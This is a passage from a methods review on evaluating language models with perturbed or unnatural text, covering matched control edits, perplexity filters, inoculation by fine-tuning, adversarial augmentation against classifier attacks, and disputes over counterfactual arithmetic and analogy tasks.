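The tester first measures how much the perturbation raises the item's total surprisal under a reference model. A program then writes many control edits that leave the wording under test alone, and the tester keeps those similar to the perturbation in size and in how much they raise surprisal. The table gives made-up values for a test of whether a classifier depends on the word "friendly".

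| Version | Words changed | Rise in total surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The staff were amicable and the room was big (perturbation) | 1 of 9 | 7.0 nats |
| The staff were friendly and the bedroom was big | 1 of 9 | 2.1 nats |
| The staff were friendly and the chamber was big | 1 of 9 | 6.8 nats |

Matching on size alone would accept either control, while matching on surprisal would select "chamber".

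Several controls per item would also make the test more informative. With 19 matched controls, a perturbation with no special effect should move the model's answer probabilities more than any of the controls does on about 5% of items. If it does so on 20%, the wording under test probably has an effect beyond making the text sound odd.

Two edits with equal surprisal, such as a typo and a rare word, may still differ in how strange they seem to a reader or how much they disrupt a model. The control should therefore be the same kind of edit as the perturbation, and people should rate a sample of both. The reference model should not be the one that wrote the edits. Some items will have no close match, and the tester should report how many.

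### Equal numbers of edited passages

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCheck*, faced a similar problem when testing whether models can tell that a set of passages contains every fact needed to answer a question. Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. One passage names the director as Ana Ruiz, and a later one gives Ana Ruiz's birthplace. To break this chain, a program changes the name in the later passage to Eva Lund. A model may then give the set a lower score because it noticed the missing link, or because the new name looks out of place. (This edit changes the correct answer on purpose, so it is not a perturbation, but the problem of control is the same.)

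Their first control changed the name to Eva Lund in both passages, which kept the chain intact. But this control set had two edited passages and the broken set had only one, so they built another broken set in which the earlier passage was also edited, to name a third person.

This matching had a large effect on one of the systems, a simple classifier that reads the internal state of Qwen3.8-27B. On 122 questions, it scored the intact set higher 30% of the time before matching and 68% after. On a separate collection of 2,276 questions, its success rate rose from 69% to about 91%.

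The number of edited passages may not be the whole explanation, because editing a second passage can also make the set less coherent. The matched sets still differ in how many new names they introduce, with one in the intact set and two in the broken set. Han and colleagues checked every edit with a program, but those checks do not test whether the passages read naturally.

Their crossed design controls naturalness more closely. It uses two new names and combines the edited passages in every possible way:

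| | Later passage names Eva Lund | Later passage names Mia Holt |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier passage names Eva Lund | Intact | Broken |
| Earlier passage names Mia Holt | Broken | Intact |

Every edited passage appears once in an intact set and once in a broken one, so oddness within a single passage cannot favour either kind of set. Suppose a model only adds up how natural each passage sounds, and the earlier passage sounds better with "Eva Lund". The model will correctly prefer the intact Lund–Lund to the broken Holt–Lund, but it will wrongly prefer the broken Lund–Holt to the intact Holt–Holt. Over all such comparisons, it will be right exactly half the time.

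Han and colleagues confirmed this with a scorer that used Llama 3.1 8B to measure the log probability of each passage separately. The scorer distinguished original sets from broken ones with an AUC of 0.997, even though it never compared the passages. In the crossed design, it was right 50% of the time, while the 11 systems under evaluation were right 81% to 98% of the time, so the systems were responding to more than odd passages.

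Ratings by three language models support the match in naturalness, though no people rated the passages. The models' average probability that a later passage read naturally fell by 0.50 to 0.60 after an edit, but it differed by at most 0.011 between the two edited versions.

The design does not equalize how well the two passages fit together. A program that only checks whether the names match is right every time, so the result shows that the systems detect mismatched names but doesn't show that they follow the reasoning. The design also works only when the factor under test is a relation between parts of the text. It cannot separate the effects of a synonym swap, because the odd word is itself the change under test.

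### Synonym swaps as placebos

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) used synonym swaps as placebo edits in a study of probes, simple classifiers that score a concept from a language model's internal state. For example, the score from a probe for how a restaurant review rates the service should not change when someone rewrites only the comments about the food. Klein trained probes on data in which food and service ratings were unrelated. With one of the two language models, rewriting the food comments typically moved the service score by 25% of the gap between positive and negative reviews, compared with 6% for the synonym swaps.

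Part of this difference may come from size, because people rewrote the food comments and made larger changes than the placebos did. Fluency was unequal in the opposite direction. Two language models judged whether each edit made a fluent text less fluent, with these results before any filtering:

| Text and tested edit | Qwen judge: tested edits | Qwen judge: placebos | gpt-oss-120b: tested edits | gpt-oss-120b: placebos |
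|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews, food comments | 15% | 51% | 5% | 8% |
| Biographies, gender | 3% | 42% | 1% | 3% |
| Amazon reviews, negation | 13% | 21% | 3% | 11% |
| Amazon reviews, first person | 21% | 21% | 16% | 12% |

For the restaurant reviews, the placebos are smaller edits, which makes the effect of the food comments look larger. They are also less fluent, which makes the effect look smaller, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. The judges also disagree so much about the placebos that the size of the fluency gap is uncertain. Klein later filtered out edits that either judge marked as less fluent, which should narrow this gap but does not make the edits equal in size.

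### Editors trained to write ordinary text

Another approach is to train a model to make edits that look ordinary. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) did this in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* to study which words a classifier relies on. Researchers often delete or mask the words that seem important and see whether the classifier's answer changes, but this leaves broken text, which may itself cause the change.

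The researchers' editors were language models trained to fill gaps in text. In training, a program hid 5% to 50% of the tokens in a labelled text, and the editor learned to restore them from the label and the remaining text. To test a classifier, the researchers hid the important words and gave the editor a different label, so that it would write replacements to suit that label.

Edited sentences counted as out-of-distribution if they were more improbable under the tested model than 99% of a sample of 200 original film-review sentences. The table shows the share of edited sentences beyond this cut-off, with ranges across three ways of choosing the important words.

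| Replacement for the important words | Gemma-2b, instruction-trained | Gemma-2b, trained further on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Editor with 1.4 billion parameters | 1.4–1.7% | 0.7–1.3% |
| Editor with 2.8 billion parameters | 1.3–2.6% | 0.4–0.9% |
| Editor with 6 billion parameters | 6.4–10.9% | 0.7–2.0% |
| Deletion | 19.9–81.4% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Mask symbols | 93.3–98.5% | 0.0–0.5% |

For the instruction-trained model, the editors' sentences were far less unusual than those with deletions or mask symbols. The last column shows a weakness of the measure. A sentence full of mask symbols is not ordinary English, but the model trained on film reviews had become insensitive to such damage. Computing the probabilities with a separate reference model, rather than the model under test, would avoid this problem.

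The cut-off is also lenient. An edit can make a very predictable sentence much less predictable and still leave it within the range of the originals, so an edited sentence that passes the test may be less natural than its original.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used editors to change the label, whereas a perturbation should preserve it. A tester could instead give such an editor the original label, which matches the format used in its training. The same editor could also write the control edits by filling gaps elsewhere in the sentence, which would give both kinds of edit a similar style. Someone would still have to check that the edits preserved the label.

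### Passing both versions through the same rewriter

If a language model writes only the perturbed items, they differ from the originals in style as well as in the factor under test. A tester can reduce the stylistic difference by having the same model rewrite the originals with the same instructions. Lu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment was similar in design, since GPT-4o-mini wrote both the common and the rare wordings.

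Suppose a model scores 90% on the originals, 86% on rewritten originals and 82% on rewritten perturbed items. Rewriting lowers the score by 4 points, and the perturbation lowers it by another 4 when both sets are rewritten. Comparing two rewritten sets also reduces the effect of memorisation. The tester should rewrite each original twice, because two rewrites of the same text can produce different answers by chance.

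The main risk is that the rewriter will undo the perturbation. It may correct typos or change "amicable" back to "friendly", and the drop would then disappear only because the perturbation was gone. The method is therefore poorly suited to testing typos or individual words. It suits factors that survive rewriting, such as a patient's gender or an irrelevant extra fact, but the tester needs to confirm that they did survive.

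Limiting what the rewriter can change reduces this risk. For the Amazon reviews, Klein asked gpt-oss-120b to propose replacements for particular phrases, such as "fails" for "doesn't work", and a program inserted them without changing the rest of the review. This prevents the model from smoothing other sentences, although the new phrase may still be awkward in context.

### Perplexity filters and the items they leave

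A perplexity filter discards edits that make the text too improbable. The simplest version applies one cut-off to all the edited texts, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test would if it were used to remove items. But Le-Cong and colleagues found with code that such a score depends heavily on how predictable the original was. If the cut-off is a mean surprisal of 5.0 nats per token, two edits that each add 0.4 nats can get different results: one that raises a plain item from 3.5 to 3.9 passes, while one that raises a technical item from 4.8 to 5.2 fails. An edit that raises an item from 3.0 to 4.9 also passes, even though it multiplies the text's perplexity by 6.7.

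Filtering on the change from the original avoids these errors, but it can still change the mix of items. For example, a synonym program's edits to technical items will fail the filter more often than its edits to plain ones. Suppose a benchmark has 100 plain and 100 technical items, and the perturbation lowers accuracy by 5 points on the plain items and 25 on the technical ones. The overall drop is 15 points. If the filter keeps 80 plain items and 20 technical ones, the drop among the remaining items is only 9 points. Comparing each item with its own original does not correct this, because the perturbation lowers accuracy by different amounts in the two groups.

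The tester can restore the original balance by weighting each remaining plain item by 1.25 and each remaining technical item by 5, which brings the estimate back to 15 points. This assumes that accuracy falls as much on the technical items that passed the filter as on those that failed it. If odd wording causes errors, accuracy probably falls less on the items that passed. The estimate also becomes less precise, because 20 technical items now carry half the weight.

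Klein's study shows how much a filter can remove, though its filter used two language-model judges instead of perplexity. An edit passed only if both judges found that it changed only the intended attribute and did not reduce fluency. They accepted 93% of the gender edits to biographies but only 41% of the food edits to restaurant reviews. On a set of 529 human-labelled restaurant edits, the filter rejected 84% of the edits that had failed to change the intended rating (about 75), but it also rejected half of the correct ones (about 220).

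The filter also changed the result for restaurant reviews. Klein trained probes on data in which food and service ratings usually agreed, then examined the most accurate ones. With one language model, the full set of 210 food edits moved the service scores by 61% to 115% of the gap between positive and negative reviews, while the 86 accepted edits moved them by 46% to 89%. The rejected edits may have had larger effects because they changed what the review said about the service, were less fluent, or were larger, but the acceptance rates don't show which explanation is right. In the other three main tests, the filter hardly changed the size of the effect.

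In online comments, a program replaced references to Muslims or LGBTQ people with references to Christians or straight people, and the judges accepted only 13% of these edits. Most of the rejected edits changed a claim about the group as well as its name. For example, if a comment is about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple, changing "gay" to "straight" makes it describe a different event. The accepted edits therefore probably overrepresent comments that mention a group only in passing, and a probe's behaviour on them may not show how it behaves on comments about the group.

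## Whether exposure to perturbed text removes the drop

Instead of changing the text to keep naturalness equal, a tester can train the model briefly on some perturbed items and then test it on others. A few hundred examples are unlikely to teach a model a new skill such as arithmetic, but they may get it used to an odd phrase. If accuracy recovers after so little training, the model could probably do the task all along but was unfamiliar with that kind of text.

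Suppose a model scores 80% on original items and 60% on perturbed ones, and training on 100 perturbed examples raises its score on perturbed items to 78%. That recovers 18 of the 20 points lost, which suggests that most of the drop came from unfamiliarity with perturbed text.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this idea into a procedure. They take a model trained on the original dataset and measure its accuracy on the original and perturbed test sets. They then fine-tune it (continue its training) on up to 1,000 perturbed examples, stopping when its score on a separate set of original items has not improved for five passes through the data. Finally, they run both tests again. They distinguish three outcomes:

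| Original test set | Perturbed test set | What Liu and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high | Accuracy rises to about the same level | The original training data lacked variety |
| No change | No change | The model has a weakness that brief exposure does not fix |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy may or may not rise | The two datasets conflict, for example because a shortcut works in only one of them |

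They applied the procedure to six challenge sets, five of them for the entailment task. One adds "and true is true" to the end of the second sentence, and another adds "and false is not true". Neither phrase changes the correct answer, and hardly anyone would write either. With 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the original training data, a small 2017 model called ESIM closed over 90% of the gap on both sets and stayed accurate on the original, unperturbed text.

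Spelling errors gave the second outcome. Neither ESIM nor a simpler model recovered much of the gap, and a version of ESIM that also read individual characters did no better. The same happened on a test set that adds "and true is true" five times to the first sentence. But ESIM's accuracy on that set started only 2.5 points below its original score, so very strange text does not always lower accuracy much.

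The third outcome occurred on a set of new sentence pairs about numbers. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, but its accuracy on the original test set fell substantially.

These results may slightly overstate recovery because, for each number of examples, Liu and colleagues reported the training setting that scored best on the challenge set.

Recovery after fine-tuning also doesn't show whether the original drop came from odd phrasing or from reliance on a shortcut. The phrase "and false is not true" is odd, but it also contains "not", which many entailment models treat as a sign of contradiction. Fine-tuning could get the model used to the strange ending or teach it to ignore the "not", and accuracy would recover either way. A tester could compare the drop from this phrase before fine-tuning with the drop from "and true is true", which is about as odd but contains no negation.

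### Learning the pattern of the edits

A model may recover by learning how the tester made the perturbed set. Liu and colleagues found that three rules correctly label 82% of the number problems without any arithmetic:

- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
- If the second sentence contains either phrase, answer "neutral".
- Otherwise, answer "entailment".

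A model could learn such rules from 100 examples. These rules would also produce wrong answers on ordinary sentence pairs, which would explain why accuracy on the originals fell.

Liu and colleagues suspected a similar problem in Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test in which a program adds a distracting sentence to each passage. For a question about where Super Bowl 50 took place, the added sentence is "Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago". Fine-tuning on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap between one model's scores on the original and altered passages. But the distracting sentence always comes last, so the model may have learned to ignore the last sentence.

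The way to check this is to build a second perturbed set without the suspected pattern and keep it out of training. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, shuffled the sentences in each Adversarial SQuAD passage so that the distracting sentence could appear anywhere. They fine-tuned a small model on examples with the distracting sentence last, choosing the examples either at random or by how much the model's score on them had varied during an earlier round of training. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

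| Fine-tuning examples | Original passages | Distracting sentence last | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 |
| 700 chosen at random | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| 500 with the most variable scores | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 |

The random examples raised the score by 10.3 points when the distracting sentence came last, but by only 4.9 when it could be anywhere. About half of the gain therefore seems to have depended on the sentence's position. Shuffling might also make passages harder to follow, but before the fine-tuning it had lowered the model's score by only 2 points.

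The last row also shows why a tester should measure recovery against the score on the original passages before fine-tuning. The model regained only 81% of the initial gap. Its final scores on the first two sets were almost equal, which could be mistaken for full recovery, partly because its score on the original passages had fallen by 2.7 points.

Chen and Tanrikulu do not mention removing the training questions from the test sets. If those questions stayed in, the model had already seen up to 700 of the 1,787 test questions, and the gains on both perturbed sets are inflated.

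*CURRICULUM* (Chen and Gao, 2022) uses 36 entailment datasets to test particular skills, such as logic or common sense. In one check on a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, Chen and Gao trained a restricted model that was given only the second sentence of each pair. It should do badly, because the task is to compare two sentences. On 12 of the datasets, however, both models reached high accuracy, so the full model may have relied on cues in the second sentence. On only 11 did the full model do well while the restricted one did badly. The same check would work on perturbed sets.

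For the other check, they split each dataset into simple and hard items, according to how much the text helped a trained model predict the label. They then fine-tuned on one part and tested on the other. Accuracy carried over in both directions on 8 datasets and did not carry over on 21. On a dataset about relations between things, the model scored 83% when trained and tested on simple items and 98% when trained and tested on hard ones. It scored 38% when trained on simple items and tested on hard ones, and 53% in the other direction. Each part seems to have had its own pattern. This is a severe test, because the hard items include some on which the usual cues mislead. Still, high accuracy after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model has learned the skill.

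### Training with missing words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh filled the gaps left by hidden words with ordinary text, whereas Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trained the model on text with words missing. In their *counterfactual training*, every training item appears twice, once complete and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. Both versions have the original label.

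The extra training hardly affected accuracy on complete text. The table gives average results for BERT models on six datasets.

| Dataset | Standard training | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (entailment) | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 74.2% | 73.8% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 58.8% | 57.4% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.9% | 92.4% |
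| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 69.0% | 67.8% |

The average loss was 0.7 points. On SNLI items with missing words, the retrained models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than the standard ones.

Hase and colleagues also compared several ways of removing the same words, a useful control because each leaves the model with nearly the same information. With standard training on film reviews, replacing the words' internal representations with zeros gave accuracy up to 10.5 points lower than replacing the words with mask symbols. Missing information cannot easily explain that difference, so much of it probably comes from how strange the input is to the model. After counterfactual training on SNLI, the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. The largest that Hase and colleagues single out as significant was 2.2 points, with 80% of the words removed.

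The 22.9-point gain is harder to interpret. When only a few words remain, they often do not determine the answer, but training still rewards the model for giving the original label. The model may therefore learn to guess from cues, such as a negation word in the second sentence, and some of the gain would then come from better guessing instead of familiarity with perturbed text.

Hase and colleagues also point out that a retrained model is a different model. Its accuracy shows what a model of this type can do with suitable training. Even if the retrained model does well, removing words from the input still changed the original model's answers.

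### Training with substituted words

Hauser and colleagues, whose human raters rejected most of the substitutions in successful attacks on BERT, also tested whether training could help BERT withstand such attacks. During training, their program finds the words that most affect the model's output and replaces up to 40% of the words with neighbours in an embedding, favouring the less similar ones. It adds the altered text to the training batch with its original label. This form of *data augmentation* is much faster than running the attack programs on the whole training set.

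Their abstract reports attack success rates below 5%, but this result also depends on a second step, which they call post-processing. This step makes eight versions of each text with random substitutions, adds up the model's scores for each label, and picks the label with the highest total. The next table separates the two steps. "Success" is the share of texts that TextFooler made the classifier mislabel.

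| Defence | News: accuracy | News: success | Yelp: accuracy | Yelp: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Augmentation | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| Post-processing | 87.9% | 10.3% | 94.5% | 6.1% |
| Both | 93.8% | 3.9% | 96.6% | 4.4% |

With exposure alone, TextFooler still succeeded on about half of the news articles and almost a third of the Yelp reviews. The success rates below 5% probably understate how often a real attack would succeed. Hauser and colleagues applied post-processing only after TextFooler had finished altering the texts, so the program could not search for substitutions that would survive it. They acknowledge this and leave open how well the defence would work against such a search.

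The accuracy columns show the effect of exposure more clearly because they do not depend on an attack program's search. With post-processing, the model classifies each unaltered text from heavily scrambled versions of it. This lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 6.7 points on news and 2.8 on Yelp, but the augmented model's by only 1.0 and 0.5. Training on similar substitutions therefore removed over 80% of the loss caused by random ones.

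Augmentation can also make a model less sensitive to words that matter, even as attack success falls. If a substitute changes the meaning of a review but the review keeps its original label, training on it teaches the model to ignore the change.

### When exposure does not help

Accuracy may fail to recover because the training set is too small for the variety of edits. The phrase "and true is true" is the same every time, so a model can learn to handle it from a few examples. Typos can change "friendly" alone in dozens of ways, and most of the misspellings in the test will not have appeared among 1,000 training examples. This variety may partly explain why Liu and colleagues' models failed on spelling errors. A tester can check by adding training examples in stages. If accuracy is still rising at the largest size, the tester cannot yet attribute the failure to the model.

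A larger pretrained model had the same difficulty. In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) used RoBERTa to judge whether a statement follows from a table of facts. They fine-tuned it on 500 examples of one kind of edit at a time. Training on typos raised its accuracy on other statements with typos from 57.3% to 59.2%. But its accuracy on the main original test set rose more, from 72.7% to 75.3%, so the small gain on typos may have come from extra training on the task. A second model fine-tuned on 500 unedited examples would provide a control.

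Training on altered numbers had a much larger effect. Accuracy rose from 67.2% to 85.4% on other altered numbers, and from 70.2% to 83.0% on altered place names, even though this training included none. Accuracy on the original test set fell to 62.1%. In the examples from Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, both kinds of edit turn a true statement into a false one. If most of the edited statements are false, the model could have improved on both sets by answering "contradiction" more often.

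An uneven mix of labels can also make exposure look harmful. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) edited statements about tables in ways that either kept or reversed the answer. RoBERTa scored 69.6% on the edits that kept the answer and 51.5% on those that reversed it. Both groups involve similar kinds of edit, so odd wording is unlikely to explain the difference. Fine-tuning on 100 edited statements raised accuracy on the answer-reversing edits to 57.9% but reduced it on the main original test set from 74.9% to 67.4%. The researchers suggest that the model relied on patterns that hold in only one of the datasets.

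However, none of the edited statements had the label "neutral", so the fine-tuning may have taught the model to avoid that answer. On a sample of original statements with the other two labels, accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.1%, which suggests that most of the loss was on neutral statements. This explanation fits a second experiment with altered tables less well, because accuracy on statements with the other two labels fell by 6 points there. A tester can avoid the problem by giving the training examples the same mix of labels as the original dataset.

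More data does not always help either. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on 179,335 Yelp reviews that TextFooler itself had altered, but TextFooler's success rate afterwards was 95.1%, slightly higher than without the training. They suspect that the examples were too mild, since 26% of them differed from the original by only one or two words. The faster augmentation, which ran for twelve passes through the data instead of two, had reduced the rate to 29.8%, so a single failure to recover is weak evidence that a model cannot adapt.

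### Large language models and prompts

Liu and colleagues could attribute recovery to a gap in the training data because they knew what the data contained. Researchers can rarely know this for large language models. If 100 examples with typos restore a model's accuracy, its training data may have contained little text of that kind, or it may have contained a great deal and the model needed only a sign that such text would appear in this task. The recovery shows that the drop is easy to remove, but not what was missing from the training data. Training on web text with many typos also doesn't make every model immune to them, since typos still lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

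A tester can also expose a model to perturbed text through the prompt, without fine-tuning. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues designed several prompts to do this for GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and other models from 2022 and 2023. The basic prompts describe the task, with or without worked examples that use unedited statements. A second kind adds a description and worked examples of one type of edit, and a third covers all five types. Because long prompts were a problem for these models, the third kind comes in two versions, one with fuller descriptions and one with more examples. The researchers tested each model on both the edited statements and their originals to see whether a prompt made the model worse on ordinary text.

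Worked examples of edited statements can help both by showing the model how to do the task and by making the edits familiar. To isolate the effect of familiarity, the comparison prompt should contain the same number of unedited examples. Neither prompt should describe the edit, because a warning about typos could help even without examples. Suppose a model scores 80% on original items. On perturbed items, it scores 68% after unedited examples and 76% after edited versions of the same examples. Exposure has then removed 8 points of the 12-point drop. Because a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, this result applies to the model that people use and avoids Hase and colleagues' objection about retrained models.

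If a model has memorised benchmark answers, exposure to perturbed text can seem only partly effective even when it makes the new wording fully familiar. Suppose a model scores 90% on a public benchmark, but 6 of those points come from memorised answers that it cannot recall once the wording changes. On perturbed items it scores 80%. Exposure can raise that score only to 84%, so the tester would conclude that familiarity explains just 4 of the 10 points. On newly written questions, the model would score 84% before perturbation and 80% after it, and the same exposure would close the whole gap.

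## When a drop on unnatural text still counts as a failure

Suppose a tester has shown that odd wording caused a drop, perhaps because an equally odd control edit lowered accuracy just as much. A critic can still say that the model failed, and might argue as follows:

- A competent reader copes with odd wording.
- The edit has not changed the correct answer.
- Therefore, a model that gives a wrong answer to an oddly worded item lacks the competence, whatever caused the error.

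The argument that a drop on unnatural text still counts as a failure is persuasive for mild edits. Anyone who can judge hotel reviews will see that "The staff were amicable and the room was sizeable" is positive, so a model that labels it negative should still count as failing, even if the vocabulary is rare.

The assumption that people can still judge the edited text correctly does not hold for every edit. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers labelled reviews edited by TextFooler almost as accurately as unedited ones, but their accuracy on those edited by BAE was close to chance. People also did worse on White and Arase's grammatical contrasts when the words were very rare. If people fail on the same items, a model's errors do not show that it falls short of a competent reader.

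The conclusion also doesn't establish which ability the model lacks. A model that mislabels "The staff wrre friendly and the rooom was big" may judge sentiment well but read misspelled words badly. If so, the error is still a failure, but not of sentiment analysis, which the tester may have wanted to measure.

### Three claims a drop might support

Naturalness matters most when a tester claims that a model lacks a skill, such as arithmetic or sentiment analysis. A model that has the skill may still fail on oddly worded input because it misunderstands the text. The tester therefore needs matched control edits, or a natural way to make the same change.

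If the claim is that the model will fail for real users, the cause of the drop matters much less than how often users write like the perturbed text. A typo that confuses the model is a problem for a company whose customers make typos, even if the model can do the task perfectly on clean text. A large drop on wording that no customer would use is weak evidence that the model will fail for that company's customers.

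Naturalness matters least if the claim is that someone can make the model fail on purpose. A spammer needs only one message that passes the filter, however strange it is. The message has to look ordinary only if a person will also check it. But it must still be spam, because a message that no longer advertises anything has not beaten the filter.

### Addition in base 9

The longest dispute about the skill claim concerns counterfactual tasks, which keep the method of solving a problem but change a rule people normally take for granted. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested four language models on 11 such tasks. One was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 14 + 25 is 40 instead of 39. Another was chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped.

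Tests that change a task's rule are not perturbations in the strict sense, because they also change the correct answer. A question about base 9 can be perfectly fluent even though the rule is unfamiliar. As with unnatural text, researchers disagree about whether a drop in accuracy on this unfamiliar input means the model lacks the skill.

The table shows how GPT-4 did on two-digit sums when asked to think step by step. To check whether it understood the rule, Wu and colleagues also asked it for the number that follows a given one.

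| Base | Sums, no examples | Sums, 16 worked examples | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100.0% |

GPT-4 could count in base 9 but got most base-9 sums wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but less common. This fits the evidence that accuracy can depend on how common the input is.

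Sixteen worked examples closed about four-fifths of the gap between base 9 and base 10. By the reasoning behind inoculation, most of the drop came from unfamiliarity, but the examples also show the model how to do the sum. Wu and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap and conclude that the models have some general ability but also rely on procedures that work only under the usual rules.

They also think people might do worse under unfamiliar rules when short of time, but not necessarily when able to work slowly and check their answers. They draw on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what someone knows how to do, and performance, which is what they manage on a given occasion. This is a hypothesis, as they did not test people on the tasks.

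Without human scores, it is hard to rule out that the new tasks are simply harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit to reason about and that sums in base 9 have more digits on average.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers did test people in a related dispute about analogies. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved several kinds of analogy problem at least as well as university students. In one kind, the solver sees "a b c d" change to "a b c e" and has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m".

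In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) argued that GPT-3 might have seen similar problems in training. They gave it a shuffled alphabet beginning "x y l k w b" and made some changes move a letter two places along it instead of one, so that "x y l k" became "x y l b". GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six problem types, while 121 students were about as accurate as on ordinary problems. GPT-3 did much better at sorting letters and removing duplicates, which only require rearranging or deleting letters already in the problem.

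In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models count badly. To separate the two skills, they gave GPT-4 a tool for running code, which it mostly used to look up positions. They also tested 99 people on problems with adjacent letters and 97 others on problems that skipped a letter.

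GPT-4 did significantly worse than people without the tool, but with the tool it did not differ significantly from them (p = 0.50). It did about as well with a newly shuffled alphabet, so it had probably not memorised the published problems.

The counting explanation has some direct support. On one problem type, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. It got only one of ten problems right, and that was the only one where it used code to find the size of the skip.

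However, the two versions of GPT-4 also had different instructions. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from reasoning step by step. The test with code was also small. By their error counts, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems with adjacent letters and 30 of 60 that skipped a letter, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of several percentage points between GPT-4 and people.

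Some errors are also debatable. Suppose "a d c b e" becomes "a b c d e", and the solver must change "m j k l i" in the same way. Sorting the letters gives "i j k l m", which counts as correct. Swapping the second and fourth letters gives "m l k j i", which also fits the example but counts as wrong. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors (46%) followed a valid alternative rule. For people, *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives a share of 38.59%, from earlier work by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell. An answer key that accepts only one rule therefore understates the ability of both GPT-4 and people.

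### Later tests of the same claim

Later in 2024, Lewis and Mitchell extended their earlier work in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. On the simplest letter problems, averaged over ordinary, shuffled and symbol alphabets, people scored 75.4% and GPT-4 scored 45.2%. These problems mostly require only the next or previous letter in the list, which the models could usually name when asked directly. Difficulty with counting therefore explains this result less well than it explains the results on problems that skip a letter.

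Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit matrices, which Webb and colleagues had cited as a completely new task that GPT-3 could not have seen. A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid of numbers that follows a pattern, with the bottom-right number missing. They moved the gap to a random position in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

| Solver | Original | Gap moved | Symbols for digits |
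|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Symbols make the grid look much stranger, but accuracy hardly changed. The comparison is not exact, because the symbol version left out problems in which the digits rise or fall. Moving the gap leaves the grid looking ordinary, yet GPT-4's accuracy fell by 33 points while people's rose by almost 6. Neither strange text nor greater difficulty for people explains that loss. A failure to find the gap doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4 named the gap's position correctly in all nine tests on a simple grid.

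The models again had to answer immediately, whereas people could take their time. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could not reliably solve these grids without writing out its working, but it does not show what the model could do if allowed to.

Models that reason at length before answering can also lose accuracy on altered puzzles. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues tested two of them on puzzles similar to digit matrices in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025). On an altered set, OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6% to 17.0%, although it used 3.4 times as many reasoning tokens, and DeepSeek R1 fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. But the altered puzzles are clearly harder, because they have longer rules, a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the puzzle shows. Without human scores on the same puzzles, the drop cannot show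 that these models depend on familiar formats more than people do.

The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) interprets the results with altered alphabets as a weakness in how GPT models retrieve and abstract relations. It also describes a study by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3 matched people on an analogy task involving word meanings, while GPT-4 and a large Llama model did not. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

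The dispute is partly about which system to judge. GPT-4 without tools was less reliable than people on analogy problems in unfamiliar alphabets, which was a real failure for anyone using it that way. But this does not show that it could not reason by analogy at all, because it did far better when it could use code and write out its reasoning.

### What a human baseline can decide

A human baseline tests the critic's first premise directly. People have to answer the perturbed items themselves, since rating how natural the items sound does not show whether people can solve them. The tester can then compare the change in people's accuracy with the change in the model's. For the moved gap in the digit matrices, GPT-4's change was 39 points worse than people's. Comparing only the scores on altered items would give 29 points, because it would leave out GPT-4's higher score on the original items.

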